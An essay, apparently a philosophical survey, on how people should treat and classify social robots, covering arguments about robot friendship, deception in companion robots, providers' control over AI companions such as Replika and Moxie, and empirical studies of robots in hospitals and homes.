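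Wang and colleagues also tested whether other people share Sparrow's intuition. They gave 146 American adults four short stories about someone's treatment of a robot. Each participant read stories from one of ten levels, from very bad conduct to very good, and rated the person's virtues and how permissible the conduct was. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average virtue rating was about 3.1 for the worst conduct and 7.9 for the best. These averages are almost equally far from the midpoint of 5.5, so participants praised good treatment about as strongly as they condemned bad treatment.

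The study has weaknesses. Answers to the three questions about permissibility agreed poorly with one another, with a reliability score of 0.29 where researchers usually want at least 0.7. Participants also hardly distinguished between the four virtues and seem to have rated people simply as good or bad. Even a better survey couldn't settle Sparrow's claim, because it is about how we *should* judge people. Still, the results give him less reason to assume that most people share his intuition.

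### The virtuous servant owner

Sparrow thinks the widow shouldn't be cruel to her robot but has no particular reason to thank it for bringing her tea. Mois Navon, who works on Jewish philosophy at Bar-Ilan University, thinks she should thank it. He is writing about robots that have no minds but behave as if they did. In his view, an owner who treats such a robot as a mere machine has to suppress her natural empathy, and may start to treat people as objects. But he also thinks that treating the robot as human-like carries the risks Bryson described, and that the owner may forget what a real relationship involves.

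Navon's solution comes from Maimonides, the medieval Jewish philosopher and legal scholar. In his *Laws of Slaves*, Maimonides first states that the law lets an owner work a heathen slave relentlessly. He then says that virtue and wisdom demand much more. The owner should share every dish with his slave, and shouldn't humiliate him by word or deed. He should speak calmly and listen to the slave's complaints. Navon rejects human slavery in any form, but he thinks that this is how the owner of a social robot should behave, leaving out the food. He asks her to:

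- speak calmly to the robot and say "please" and "thank you"
- never scream at it, hit it or humiliate it
- listen when it objects to how she is treating it, which means that its makers must program it to object

The robot remains its owner's property, and she may switch it off whenever she likes. Navon wants her to think of it as a servant, or even a slave, because nobody wants to be a slaveholder. If she begins to feel that there is somebody inside the robot, the word "slave" will make her recoil and remember that it is a machine. He would not let robots be companions at all.

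Good manners toward the robot are meant to protect the owner's character, and the label "slave" is meant to protect her sense of reality. The label may not work. It depends on being repugnant, but Navon recommends saying "servant" because that word is less polarising, which loses much of the effect. He also quotes Frederick Douglass, who had been enslaved, on a kind woman who became fierce once she had learned to be a slaveholder. Navon blames the idea that she had to treat a human being as less than human, and notes that an obedient machine would never give its owner reason to impose her will. But Douglass's story also suggests that people can get used to being masters rather than recoil, as Navon needs them to.

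A simpler reason to be polite to the robot is that it saves the widow from switching between two ways of speaking. If she says "thank you" whether a robot or a nurse brings her tea, she won't be curt with the nurse by mistake. This habit isn't virtue in Sparrow's sense, and it doesn't require her to think of herself as anyone's master.

### Reasons that come from other people

Coeckelbergh has proposed four reasons for giving robots what he calls *indirect moral standing*. This means that we should limit what we do to a robot because of how people relate to it, whatever the robot itself is like. He thinks any one of them is sufficient:

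- Other people would see someone who mistreated the robot as a bad person, or as a danger to humans.
- A person has become attached to the robot.
- The robot takes part in play or work that is good for people and ought to continue.
- The person dealing with the robot seriously doubts whether it has moral standing of its own.

He compares an ordinary teddy bear with an imaginary "Teddy Bear 2.0", an intelligent robot that responds to its owner. A child's love gives us a reason not to damage either. But the robot may inspire stronger attachment and more doubt, and so gain more standing.

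Attachment and shared activity give us reasons not to damage a robot that comforts patients or helps nurses, even if its owner wouldn't mind. These reasons also explain why the daughter should talk to her mother before wiping the robot's memory, although they don't give her mother a veto. They disappear once nobody is attached to the robot or needs it, as we would expect if the duties were owed to people.

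The reason based on doubt is different because the person is worried about wronging the robot. Coeckelbergh calls this reason indirect because it starts from the person's uncertainty, not from any known property of the robot. But doubt is a good reason for caution only if it is reasonable, and a company can create doubt by training a robot to plead. Coeckelbergh partly addresses this problem by letting others challenge each person's doubts.

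### Legal protection

Kate Darling's *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2012) considers whether the law should give robotic companions limited protection, like the protection animal abuse laws give animals. Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, argues that we protect animals partly because we bond with them, not only because they feel pain. People also bond with social robots, so a society that protects animals because of such bonds has a similar reason to protect robots. In an IEEE Spectrum guest post of the same title, she accepts that these robots are not inherently different from toasters, though we perceive them differently.

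Darling also ran a workshop in which she asked people to "torture" toy robot dinosaurs called Pleos. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Should Robots Have Rights?*, one man eventually struck a toy with a hatchet, and the room fell silent. The reaction shows how strongly people can feel about a robot, but it doesn't show that the law should enforce those feelings.

In a talk described in *Kate Darling on robot ethics* (Zuckerman, 2013), Darling told the audience about a woman who said she wouldn't mind torturing a robot and asked whether that made her a bad person. Darling answered that it did. A listener, Tim Davies, objected that her argument was about character, whereas the law generally deals with consequences. Being a bad person isn't a crime, and lawmakers who wanted to punish people for what they do to their own robots would need better evidence that it harms somebody.

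The comparison with animals is also weaker than it looks. Animal cruelty laws commonly protect strays that nobody is fond of, which suggests that people's attachment to animals isn't the main reason for these laws. If the aim is to protect people's attachments, a hospital can simply forbid staff to mistreat a robot that patients love.

### Sex robots

Kathleen Richardson, who founded the Campaign Against Sex Robots, explained her objection to them in *Sex Robot Matters* (Technology and Society, 2017). She wrote that the machines available were dolls with motors and speech programs, mostly in the form of women or girls. She was less concerned with the technology than with the relationship it imitates.

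Richardson points out that supporters of sex robots compare the robots with prostitutes. David Levy, one of the best-known supporters, has proposed robots as an alternative to human sex workers. He expects their affection to be more convincing than a prostitute's because makers will program it into them. Richardson argues that a man who buys sex treats the seller as an object and ignores what she feels. A robot would give him the same one-sided encounter without anyone who could protest. She concludes that if a practice is unethical between people, we shouldn't extend it to machines.

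On Richardson's account, buying sex is wrong because the buyer ignores the seller's feelings. A defender of sex robots can reply that a robot has no feelings to ignore. Hitting a punchbag isn't a mild form of assault, although we might feel differently if it had a colleague's face on it. To condemn sex robots in general, Richardson needs to show that they change how users treat people, or that using them is vicious in itself.

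Neither side has much evidence about how mistreating robots affects people. Sparrow reports that many social psychologists and some feminists think sexist media make people behave in more sexist ways, while many scholars of games and culture see little or no sign of this and stress that national rates of sexual offences don't show such an effect. He also notes that people who expect sex robots to provide a harmless outlet are making a claim about effects too. Levy's sex robots would spare women from prostitution only if men used them instead of buying sex. Richardson doubts that they would help, since automation in other industries hasn't ended inequality.

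The argument from character is stronger, but it applies to some sex robots much more than to others. Sparrow imagines that your former partner builds a robot that looks like you, then sexually assaults it. This seems wrong even if you never find out. The same reasoning applies to a robot that pretends to resist so that its user can act out a rape, and to one in the form of a child, because the user's pleasure comes from the abuse the robot represents.

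It is much harder to condemn a lonely widower whose robot resembles nobody and who likes to imagine that it is fond of him. He may be deceiving himself, but he isn't enjoying the thought of anyone's suffering. Richardson could still object that the widower is getting used to a partner that never wants anything from him. His friends might reasonably worry about that, but it isn't a good enough reason to ban the robot.

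## Robots as companions

"Companion" has at least three meanings, so people can use the word differently without disagreeing about the robot itself. A widower who likes to imagine that his robot is fond of him might call it his companion. The company that sold it to him might also call it a companion, while a philosopher might say that it isn't one.

### What "companion" can mean

The word "companion" can name a type of product, as it does in IFR's statistics. A robot is a companion in this sense if the company sells it as one, even if the buyer never uses it.

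"Companion" can also describe a bond that the user feels. Weber-Guskar (2021), in *How to feel about emotionalized artificial intelligence?*, calls this an affective relationship. It develops through long interaction, and the person enjoys the partner's company and is sad when things go badly for it. In one of her examples, Karen lives with a toy robot dinosaur called Pleo. A friend's child breaks it, and the friend offers to buy another, but Karen doesn't want a replacement because she was attached to that particular dinosaur.

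People also form such bonds with robots that aren't sold as companions. Soldiers in Iraq gave a bomb disposal robot called Boomer a military funeral with a 21-gun salute, according to a 2017 essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.

In the strictest sense, companionship is reciprocal, so each side cares how the other is doing and can let the other down. Different claims about the widow's robot depend on different senses:

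| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| "It belongs in the sales figures for companion robots." | The company sells it to keep people company. |
| "She would grieve if her daughter sold it." | She feels a bond with it. |
| "It betrayed her confidence." | The relationship is reciprocal. |
| "She has a friend at home, so she needs fewer visitors." | The relationship is reciprocal, unless all that matters about friends is how they make us feel. |

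Sellers benefit when customers confuse these senses. Replika, a chatbot app, advertises a companion that is "always here to listen and to talk. Always on your side". Many users do feel a bond with it. Lott and Hasselberger quote one who has friends and family but says that an AI companion called Mina fills some of the quiet corners of everyday life. Replika chose to publish that testimony on its own website, but there is no reason to doubt the feeling. Being on someone's side, however, requires loyalty, and neither the sale nor the user's feelings can make the app loyal.

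### Danaher's case for robot friendship

John Danaher, a philosopher at the University of Galway, thinks robots could be our friends in the fullest sense. He argued for this in the IEET essay and again in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019). He starts from Aristotle's three kinds of friendship:

- In a utility friendship, people value what they gain from each other, such as money or contacts.
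- In a pleasure friendship, they value the enjoyment, as regular tennis partners do.
- In a virtue friendship, they wish each other well, share values and make each other better people.

*Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development* explains that Aristotle considered only virtue friendship complete, because people pursue it for its own sake. Philosophers often say that this kind of friendship requires mutual good will, authenticity, equality and a wide range of interaction. Danaher accepts these conditions for the sake of argument but thinks robots could meet them. According to Prescott and Robillard (2020) in *Are friends electric?*, he sees the obstacles as technical rather than metaphysical.

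The range of interaction is the easiest condition to meet. Friends do many different things together, and most robots could do only a few, but Danaher expected engineers to solve this. They have made progress. The philosopher Benjamin Lange notes in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) that AI systems now remember earlier conversations, adapt to their users and manage tasks over long periods.

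Critics doubt that people and robots could be equals, because robots are better than us at some things, such as calculation, and worse at others. Danaher replies that a robot would only need to seem roughly equal to us. Unequal talents are no obstacle, since a chess champion can be friends with someone who can't play. Unequal power is a harder problem, because the widow's daughter can switch the robot off, wipe its memory and sell it, however confidently it talks. *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* reports a similar worry from the scholar Henrik Sætra, who thinks love with a robot would be deficient because it would rest on power, convenience and control.

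Mutual good will and authenticity are the most difficult conditions. A robot without an inner life can't wish anyone well, and a manufacturer that makes it sound caring seems to be misrepresenting it. Danaher's reply runs roughly as follows:

1. We can't look into our friends' minds, so we judge their good will and authenticity by how they behave.
2. We consider this good enough to call them our friends.
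3. A robot could one day behave just as well.
4. It would be arbitrary to demand more of the robot than we demand of people.
5. Therefore we could reasonably call such a robot our friend.

According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, Danaher thinks "certain consistent performances" satisfy both conditions in ordinary friendships. He defends a similar test for moral status, which he calls ethical behaviourism.

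The argument confuses evidence that someone cares about us with the caring itself. Doctors diagnose measles from the rash, but someone who paints red spots on his face doesn't have measles. We also have evidence besides behaviour. A human friend has the same kind of brain as we do, and nobody designed her to seem fond of us. Kind words from a robot are weaker evidence than the same words from her, because a company designed the robot to seem fond of us.

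Danaher also asks how a robot that put its manufacturer's interests before ours would differ from a human friend who betrayed us. Perhaps it wouldn't differ much, but when we learn that a friend was working for someone else all along, we usually conclude that they were never really our friend.

### The fallback to lesser friendships

Danaher thinks it matters more that robots can be our friends in a lesser sense, for utility or pleasure. These friendships don't require mutual care, and one side can get all the benefits. Two people can enjoy playing tennis together even if one lies about his job and family. By this standard, a robot can already be the widow's friend.

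If one side gets all the benefits and the other feels nothing, a utility friendship is hard to distinguish from owning a useful appliance. Danaher's fallback argument, that robots can at least be utility friends, supports the claim that people can enjoy and benefit from a bond with a robot. Most of his critics could accept this and still deny that the robot is a friend.

Some people might worry that lesser friendships with robots would cut people off from better ones. Danaher considers whether old people might have no company except robots, and whether people used to undemanding robots might begin to treat their human friends as sources of pleasure and convenience. He calls the first fear fanciful, because he doesn't think anyone will force people to deal only with robots. He thinks it more likely that families will neglect old relatives because they find the care unpleasant.

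But neglect can isolate someone as effectively as force, for instance if the widow's daughter visits less often because the robot is there. People may also choose the machine themselves. In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers that Lange cites, one in three said they had chosen an AI companion over a real person for a serious conversation. This doesn't show that they lost friends as a result, and some may have had nobody suitable to talk to.

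Danaher thinks robots could improve human friendships, because people find it hard to meet as equals when one depends on the other for care. If a robot fetches a widow's glasses and reminds her about her tablets, her daughter can spend the visit talking to her. This is a good reason to buy the robot, but as a tool rather than a companion, because a silent machine with no personality would help the two women in the same way.

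Prescott and Robillard question whether Aristotle's ideal is the right standard. They point out that relationships with pets and with people who need care are often unequal, but we don't consider them second-rate. This is a good objection to the equality condition, but not to the condition of mutual good will, because a dog does seem to care whether its owner comes home, even though it is not her equal.

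Other philosophers ask to what extent a machine can be a friend. Ryland argues in *It’s Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It* that friendship comes in degrees, and that people can already have some degree of it with social robots. Valerie Tiberius, according to Open Forum's *Artificially yours…*, proposes to list the reasons we value friendship and ask which of them a chatbot could satisfy. Her approach is more useful to the widow than deciding whether to call the robot a friend. The robot can listen at three in the morning, when few of the widow's friends would, but it can't be glad to see her.

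### Nyholm and Coggins on what a performance lacks

Nyholm thinks it matters whether a companion is glad to see us. Utrecht University's *Can humans be friends with a robot?* summarises interviews he gave about his 2020 book *Humans and Robots*. He said that we care about what other people think, and that robots can't create the same intimacy because they have no emotions. Suppose a widow finds out that a neighbour who has visited her every week for years was an actor paid by her daughter. He behaved faultlessly and might have kept visiting until she died, but she would still feel that she had lost a friend, or had never had one. If only his behaviour mattered, she would have no reason to be upset.

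Lange reports that Nyholm, in a later book, argues that AI lacks vulnerability, irreplaceability and projects of its own. But Nyholm doesn't dismiss every bond with a robot. Lange describes Nyholm's earlier position as cautiously permissive because it treats relationships between people and robots as genuine but asymmetric.

Thomasin Coggins, a researcher at Radboud University, challenges Danaher on sociological grounds. Some defenders of robot friendship rely on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared everyday life to the theatre. A waiter acts friendly whether or not he likes his customers, and friends tell white lies and pretend to listen to boring stories. The defenders argue that if friends perform too, a robot that performs well enough can be a friend. Coggins (2025), in *Friends are not “electric” (characters)*, calls this "the performance account" and thinks its defenders misread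 Goffman, whose performers also spend time offstage.

Her main example comes from research on "passing", in which people hide a stigmatised identity to avoid discrimination. A gay man lets everyone at his office think he is straight. After many lunches with a colleague he trusts, he tells this colleague the truth. He can't do this and keep up the performance, at least with that colleague, and in dropping it he invites the colleague to become his friend. Coggins argues that all friendships require something similar, though usually with less at stake:

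1. To become friends with someone, we must truthfully tell them something about our lives that we don't tell everybody.
2. Robots don't experience anything, so they have no lives to tell anyone about.
3. Therefore robots can't become our friends.

The example persuasively shows that friendship involves more than acting like a friend. But whether a robot has a biography depends on what counts as one. The widow's robot could truthfully report that it spent the spring on a hospital ward and once fell down the stairs. It would risk nothing by telling her, though, whereas the man at the office could lose his job or his colleague's respect. This difference brings Coggins close to Nyholm's point about vulnerability.

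Her first premise is also too strict, because small children make friends before they have anything to hide. Her second premise applies only to robots without experiences, so a robot person of the kind Petersen imagines could meet her condition. But the argument is still a good one for robots now on sale.

Coggins adds that people who think of a robot as a friend will confide in it. Many robots send what they hear to their manufacturers, and a manufacturer may sell information about its users. She thinks that even a robot that sent nothing would wrong its users by inviting them to confide things that only somebody who cares about them should hear. However, people also confide in diaries, which don't care about them but don't pretend to, so a robot wrongs its users in this way only if it misleads them.

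### Whether the bond rests on deception

The philosophers Robert and Linda Sparrow made deception their main objection to robot company for the old. As Coggins summarises their 2006 article *In the hands of machines?*, a robot may behave as if it were fond of someone while feeling nothing. If we let an old person believe in its affection, we take part in a lie. Weber-Guskar applies this reasoning to affective relationships with machines in general:

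1. Someone in an affective relationship must believe that the other side has emotions.
2. Robots and chatbots don't have emotions.
3. Therefore other people have deceived this person, or she has deceived herself.
4. Deception and self-deception are wrong.
5. Therefore the relationship is wrong.

People can love a robot without believing that it loves them back, just as they love old cars and wedding rings. Weber-Guskar describes people who know what they have bought, including Cheng, who lives with a hologram called Azuma. Azuma sends him messages during the day and says she is looking forward to his coming home. Cheng could be doing what we do when we read a novel. We know that Anna Karenina doesn't exist, but we imagine her as real and feel for her. The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn calls this *imaginative perception*, and we don't consider novels dishonest because of it.

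Weber-Guskar sees a problem with this comparison. We put a novel down and return to our lives, and nothing we say changes what Anna Karenina does, but Azuma is part of Cheng's daily life and answers him. Cheng might find it hard to keep up an imaginative game all day for years, or to tell the game from self-deception. Weber-Guskar replies that self-deception is at least less bad than deceiving others, and that a happy illusion may sometimes be better than an unhappy truth. People can also be moved without belief or make-believe, as when they watch geometric shapes chase each other across a screen.

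A more practical test is whether the bond would last if the person were told that the robot feels nothing. If the widow replied that she already knew and liked her robot anyway, nobody would be deceiving her. If she was shocked, then her affection depended on a mistake, and whoever had encouraged it would have to justify doing so. Hornsby's doctoral thesis at Leeds draws a similar distinction between users who are deluded about having a robot friend and users who are playing a game of friendship.

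Weber-Guskar restricts her defence to healthy people who chose their machines and have other relationships. The Sparrows were writing about aged care, where some people have dementia. Their objection is much stronger for a patient who can't keep in mind that the robot is a machine, because she can't play the game or pass the test. The philosopher Alexis Elder (2016) recommends considering which patients might mistake a robot for a friend and choosing designs that are unlikely to fool them, but she doesn't conclude that hospitals should ban such robots. She likes Paro, a robot seal, because few people have much to do with seals, whereas a patient could easily mistake a realistic robot baby for a real one.

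If the widow later develops dementia, her harmless companion may begin to deceive her without anyone changing the robot.

### Lange's argument about who controls the robot

Danaher and his critics mostly discuss the user and the machine. Lange thinks they have overlooked the provider. His argument doesn't depend on whether the machine has a mind. He proposes three conditions that a relationship must meet if it is to support the commitment, trust and forgiveness we expect between friends:

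- **Independence:** what each party contributes comes from within the relationship, and not from an outsider's specifications.
- **Non-control:** no outsider can decide or change at will how either party responds.
- **Non-substitutability:** no outsider can replace, rebuild or discontinue either party while the relationship nominally continues.

A friend can be independent even though her upbringing shaped her, because her character is now her own and she can resist pressure to change it. But the provider of the widow's robot sets its tone, its manner and the limits of its conversation. The robot varies its responses only within those limits, which the provider can change.

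Companions fail the condition of non-control because providers have what Lange calls *constitutive control*. Providers determine how a companion behaves, can alter it without its consent or resistance, and can end its existence as a partner. He contrasts this with the control parents have over a nanny they employ. They can set her hours, ask her to be stricter about bedtime and dismiss her. But they can't change her temperament, so if they dislike it, they have to find another nanny.

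When a provider replaces a robot's underlying software overnight, the robot no longer meets the condition that a companion cannot be swapped for another. The new system keeps the record of past conversations, so the user seems to be continuing the same relationship. When a doctor retires, by contrast, her patients know they are starting again with somebody else.

Lange says that failing any of these conditions disqualifies a relationship from being "normatively robust". That seems right for independence, but less so for non-control, because a relationship may still be meaningful even if an outsider's power to change one partner makes it fragile. For example, two old friends in a dictatorship still seem to be friends even if a government surgeon could alter one of their brains at any time, as long as he doesn't do so.

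Lange calls the provider's power *unilateral relationship revision power*. A provider has it when it can rewrite how the AI interacts and does so from outside, where the user can't hold it to account within the relationship. He doesn't think this power is wrong in itself. Novelists have it over their characters. His argument that it becomes wrong in companions can be put in these steps:

1. People who deliberately lead others to rely on them take on obligations as a result.
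2. Providers design companions, with their memory, warmth and personal attention, so that users will expect the commitment they would expect from a friend.
3. Because the provider controls the companion from outside, the relationship can't support these expectations.
4. It is wrong to create expectations that one's own arrangements can't support.
5. Therefore it is wrong, unless something more important outweighs it, to design companions in this way.

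To support the first step, Lange imagines a financial adviser who spends months winning a client's trust. The adviser can't then deny her obligations by saying that she never formally promised anything. If her firm wrote the script she followed, the firm has obligations too. Small print doesn't cancel them, and this also counts against the company behind the weather-advising robot.

Lange uses Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac* to answer the objection that users know a company runs the product. In the play, Cyrano hides under a balcony and supplies the words with which Christian woos Roxane. Even if Roxane knew about Cyrano, she couldn't hold Christian responsible for words that weren't his, and she wouldn't be talking to Cyrano when she talked to Christian. Disclosure would therefore correct her beliefs without giving her anyone to complain to.

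That is a good answer about accountability but a less convincing one about expectations. Lange claims that users who know the facts still expect commitment because the design encourages them to. Some do, but others may be like Cheng at his most sensible, enjoying the messages while knowing that the company could stop them tomorrow. The provider has led those users to feel something without leading them to expect commitment.

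### Replika and Moxie

In February 2023, Luka removed sexually explicit role-play from its app Replika. Users found that companions they had known for months had become "cold" or "a different person". Lange cites a study of Reddit discussions in which users treated the missing features as part of who their companions were and called the removal a betrayal. The case illustrates the three consequences he draws from his argument.

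He calls the first *normative hollowing*. The app invites commitment, but nobody in the relationship takes on the obligations that go with it. A friend who listens to someone's troubles and promises to be there takes on an obligation, and the other person can complain if she disappears. Replika's users heard caring words from a companion that couldn't take on obligations, and the company that wrote the software had never spoken to them as a friend.

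Another consequence is *displaced vulnerability*. Users had told their companions intimate things. After the update, a different policy governed what they had shared, and they couldn't challenge it by talking to the companion. We can confront a friend about the secrets we've told her, and she has usually told us some of hers. Lange thinks providers have a heavier responsibility than doctors or lawyers because providers create much of their users' vulnerability, while the clients of doctors and lawyers are already vulnerable when they arrive.

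Finally, there is *structural irreconcilability*. A friend who has hurt us can admit it, apologise and win back our trust. Some Replika users tried to rebuild the relationship with their altered companion, but the companion hadn't made the change. Suppose the provider makes the widow's robot brisker, and it stops asking about her late husband. If she tells it that it has changed, it may say sorry, but the provider's software produces that apology too. Even restoring the old version would be another product decision, not an apology to her. Luka could apologise publicly, but Lange thinks it would then be addressing customers.

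Losing a companion robot's online service can be worse for its users than an update. Moxie, a talking robot for young children, depended on online services run by its maker, the American company Embodied. In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing because a funding round had failed, and that the robots would stop working. Parents then had to explain to their children why an undamaged Moxie would no longer speak.

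Replika users could at least complain to a company that still existed and might listen. When a provider goes bankrupt, there may be nobody left to complain to. Lange recommends that users get advance notice of major changes, help when a service ends, and a way to take their interaction history elsewhere. Such promises are worth little unless somebody has set money aside to fulfill them.

### A robot that nobody else can change

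Lange accepts that his argument wouldn't apply to a companion that runs on the user's own equipment, if the user controls what it is like. No outsider could then revise it. Embodied moved in this direction by offering software that let technically skilled owners run Moxie from their own computers. But where a robot runs doesn't settle who controls it. If the robot in the widow's flat gets its conversation from a language model that another company runs, she still depends on an outside provider.

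If the robot ran entirely in her flat and no company could reach it, her confidences would stay at home, the robot wouldn't change overnight, and it would keep working if its maker went bankrupt. That would remove most of the displaced vulnerability, and she would have no outside updates to forgive.

Normative hollowing would remain even without the provider. By Lange's definition, it occurs when a relationship invites commitment but nobody inside it bears the obligations, and a mindless robot can't bear them wherever its software runs. This part of the problem therefore depends on what the robot is, as Nyholm and Coggins would expect, although Lange locates the flaw in the provider's control. Lange also says that even a flawless performance of caring wouldn't remove it.

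Local control also lets the user change a companion's personality, a power friends don't have over each other. If the widow can adjust the robot, she can delete whatever annoys her, including its habit of telling her to see a doctor. Locking the settings would prevent this, but then nobody could correct the robot if it gave dangerous advice about her tablets. A sensible compromise would let her refuse personality changes but accept safety repairs, although the two can be hard to separate, since a company might see an update like Luka's as a safety measure while the user sees a new personality.

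The widow may not have the robot's password. Her daughter bought the robot and probably set it up, so the daughter could make it more cheerful or stop it from mentioning a neighbour the daughter dislikes. That would make her the outsider who can change the relationship. The widow could complain to her in person, which Replika's users could not do with Luka, but only if she knew that her daughter had changed something.

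## How people class the robots they live and work with

Researchers have watched and questioned people who share their homes and workplaces with real robots, whereas philosophers mostly argue about imaginary owners such as the widow and her daughter. The researchers rarely ask anyone to choose between "tool", "servant" and "companion", so we usually have to infer the class from what people call a robot, how they treat it and what they think they owe it. These signs often conflict, even for one person and one robot.

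### One delivery robot on two kinds of ward

The best-known evidence about setting comes from *Robots in organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008), an ethnographic study of a hospital that used an autonomous delivery robot. Mutlu and Forlizzi studied staff in their ordinary surroundings instead of setting up an experiment. The robot, a box-like machine called TUG, found its own way along corridors and into lifts and announced its deliveries.

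Staff on the medical units resisted the robot. They couldn't work with interruptions, they thought the robot took more effort than it saved, and it kept getting stuck in busy, cluttered corridors. Staff on the post-partum units, which care for women who have just given birth, made it part of their routine and their social life. They had fewer emergencies, and according to Boinot, in *A robot as a co-worker?*, a member of the maintenance staff was always there to load the linen.

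The two groups also treated the robot differently. *This robot stinks!* (Carlson, Lemmon and colleagues, 2017) recounts that nurses on one ward locked it away whenever they could. Jodi Forlizzi told Scienceline, for *artificial emotional intelligence* (2013), that caregivers on a cancer ward kicked and cursed a transport robot that people decorated and serenaded in other circumstances. She thought the caregivers were projecting the stress of their surroundings onto it. A New Scientist report, reposted on a blog as *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, quotes a post-natal worker who called TUG "my buddy".

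Since both groups had the same kind of robot, its own properties can't explain the difference. But the units differed in their patients, workload and corridors, and nobody assigned nurses to them at random, so the study can't show which of these mattered most. It also covers only one hospital. We can't infer how someone classes a robot from their resentment of it, because people resent both machines and colleagues. "My buddy" is better evidence, though people say such things half-jokingly.

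A Danish study suggests that a robot's setting includes people's jobs as well as the building. For *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals*, Tornbjerg and Kanstrup (2021) interviewed 26 employees of a hospital where mobile robots pulled heavy carts through the basement. The hospital had bought the robots to spare the kitchen staff this work. The porters, who drove trucks along the same narrow corridors, gained nothing from the robots and often got stuck behind them. Some porters switched the robots off, locked them in rooms or poured food into them.

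The kitchen staff were frustrated too, partly because of the sabotage. Eight of the 16 whom Tornbjerg and Kanstrup interviewed did some of the robots' work themselves because the robots were unreliable, and the staff ended up looking after machines that were supposed to help them. The two groups worked in the same basement with the same robots, so the porters' greater hostility probably had more to do with who benefited than with where they worked. If the widow's robot saved the nurses time but blocked the cleaners' trolleys, we could expect a similar split between nurses and cleaners on her ward.

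Tornbjerg and Kanstrup also describe earlier research by Ljungblad and colleagues, who found that hospital staff might see a robot as an alien, a machine, a worker or a work partner. Their views could change as they worked more closely with it, so a survey on the day a robot arrives would be a poor guide to how staff will class it a year later.

### Owners, soldiers and mourners

In 2008, Sung and colleagues surveyed 379 owners of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner for the home. According to Tornbjerg and Kanstrup's summary of this research, technology enthusiasts tended to give their robots names, identities or personalities, and some became attached to them. In a separate study of home cleaning, Forlizzi found that a robot vacuum cleaner could change who in the household was responsible for cleaning the floors.

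Naming a machine is weak evidence that its owner considers it a companion, since people also name boats and cars that they later sell. Enthusiasts are the owners most likely to enjoy naming a robot, so their habits may not be typical. Forlizzi's finding, which covers what people did as well as how they talked, suggests that a robot can have a social role in a household without anyone treating it as a friend.

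Soldiers who work with bomb-disposal robots have a stronger reason to keep thinking of them as tools, because they send the robots to be blown up in place of people. Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal specialists for her 2013 doctoral thesis at the University of Washington. They described their robots as tools, yet some named them, compared them to people or pets, and felt angry or sad when one was destroyed. They didn't think these feelings affected their decisions.

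The interviews show that people can mourn a robot and still call it a tool, and the soldiers who held a funeral for the robot Boomer may have done the same. The interviews can't establish whether anyone hesitated to send a favourite robot towards a bomb, because a soldier might not notice the hesitation or might not want to admit it.

Sony stopped repairing its original Aibo robot dogs in 2014, and from 2015 a Buddhist temple in Japan held funerals for dogs that no longer worked. A repair company then used the bodies for spare parts. The owners had evidently cared about their individual dogs, but many of them accepted this use of the bodies, which few people would choose for a pet.

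An older study of Aibo owners also found much more affection than moral concern. Friedman, Kahn and Hagman (2003) analysed posts about the robot in online discussion forums. About 60% of the members in the sample attributed mental states to Aibo, and a similar share described some social rapport with it. Only 12% wrote about it as having moral standing, for example as deserving respect or having rights. People who post in such forums are probably more devoted than the average owner, which makes the low figure more striking. But they weren't asked about ethics, so some may have had views that they never mentioned.

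Users can also give a robot a humbler role than its makers intended. *Adapting a General Purpose Social Robot for Paediatric Rehabilitation through In-situ Design* (2017) mentions a trial in which researchers placed a service robot in the homes of 18 older people, who saw it as a toy rather than an aid. The robot's technical problems may partly explain this.

### What people say they want

In 2005 Kerstin Dautenhahn and colleagues at the University of Hertfordshire asked in a paper's title whether a robot companion should be a "friend, assistant or butler". They gave questionnaires to 28 adults who also took part in trials with a robot. When asked what role a robot should have at home, 79% chose assistant, 71% chose machine or appliance, and 46% chose servant, but few chose friend. Most wanted the robot to communicate like a human, but fewer cared whether it looked or behaved like one. Participants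 preferred it to do housework rather than look after children or animals.

These percentages add up to far more than 100, so participants could choose several roles. At least half must have chosen both "assistant" and "machine" (79 + 71 − 100 = 50), so they evidently didn't see the two as incompatible. The study was small and took place long before people could hold fluent conversations with machines. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for a year might answer differently.

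Approval also depends on the robot's job. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) compares caregivers' opinions of robots that deliver supplies, help patients move about, lift them into bed or monitor their vital signs. Caregivers expected monitoring robots to perform better than robots that lift patients into bed, but they gave both relatively low ethical ratings. They rated robots that help with mobility highest on ethics. The differences were small, at most about a third of a point, but they show that people can find a robot useful and still have moral reservations about it, which a single question about whether nurses "accept" care robots would not reveal.

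In *Towards Considerate Human-Robot Coexistence* (2026), an interview study, participants took a robot's presence as a sign that a hospital was advanced. One suggested giving the robot a uniform to help it fit into the institution. But participants also wanted hospital robots to stay within clear professional limits. One said that hospitals exist to care for patients, "not to teach them that robots are cool". Interviews like these are useful for learning people's reasons, but they don't measure how many others share them.

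The most detailed evidence about roles comes from *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, a survey of 432 American adults by Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues. The researchers asked what each side should do in seven kinds of relationship: co-workers, supervisor and assistant, teacher and student, therapist and patient, customer and seller, long-term romantic partners, and close friends. Some participants read about two humans, while others read about a human and a superintelligent AI in an imagined world ten years from now. Everyone rated how far each party should follow four relational norms, the expectations of care, authority, exchange and intimacy attached to a type of relationship.

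Participants expected friends and romantic partners to care for each other, but were often reluctant to expect this when one of them was an AI. They resisted romance with an AI even more. They also wanted the human to have at least as much authority as the AI in nearly every relationship, including those where the human would normally have less. For example, they thought a human student should have as much authority as an AI teacher.

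Not all the answers changed. Reinecke and colleagues compared the two sets using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. To calculate it, researchers find the share of each group that gave each rating or a lower one, then take the largest difference between the groups. The result is 0 if the answers have identical distributions and 1 if they don't overlap. For romance between teacher and student, it was only 0.08, so the shares never differed by more than 8 percentage points. People thought romance was inappropriate there whether or not the teacher was an AI. For exchange between romantic partners, it was 0.15, which was also too small to count as a reliable difference.

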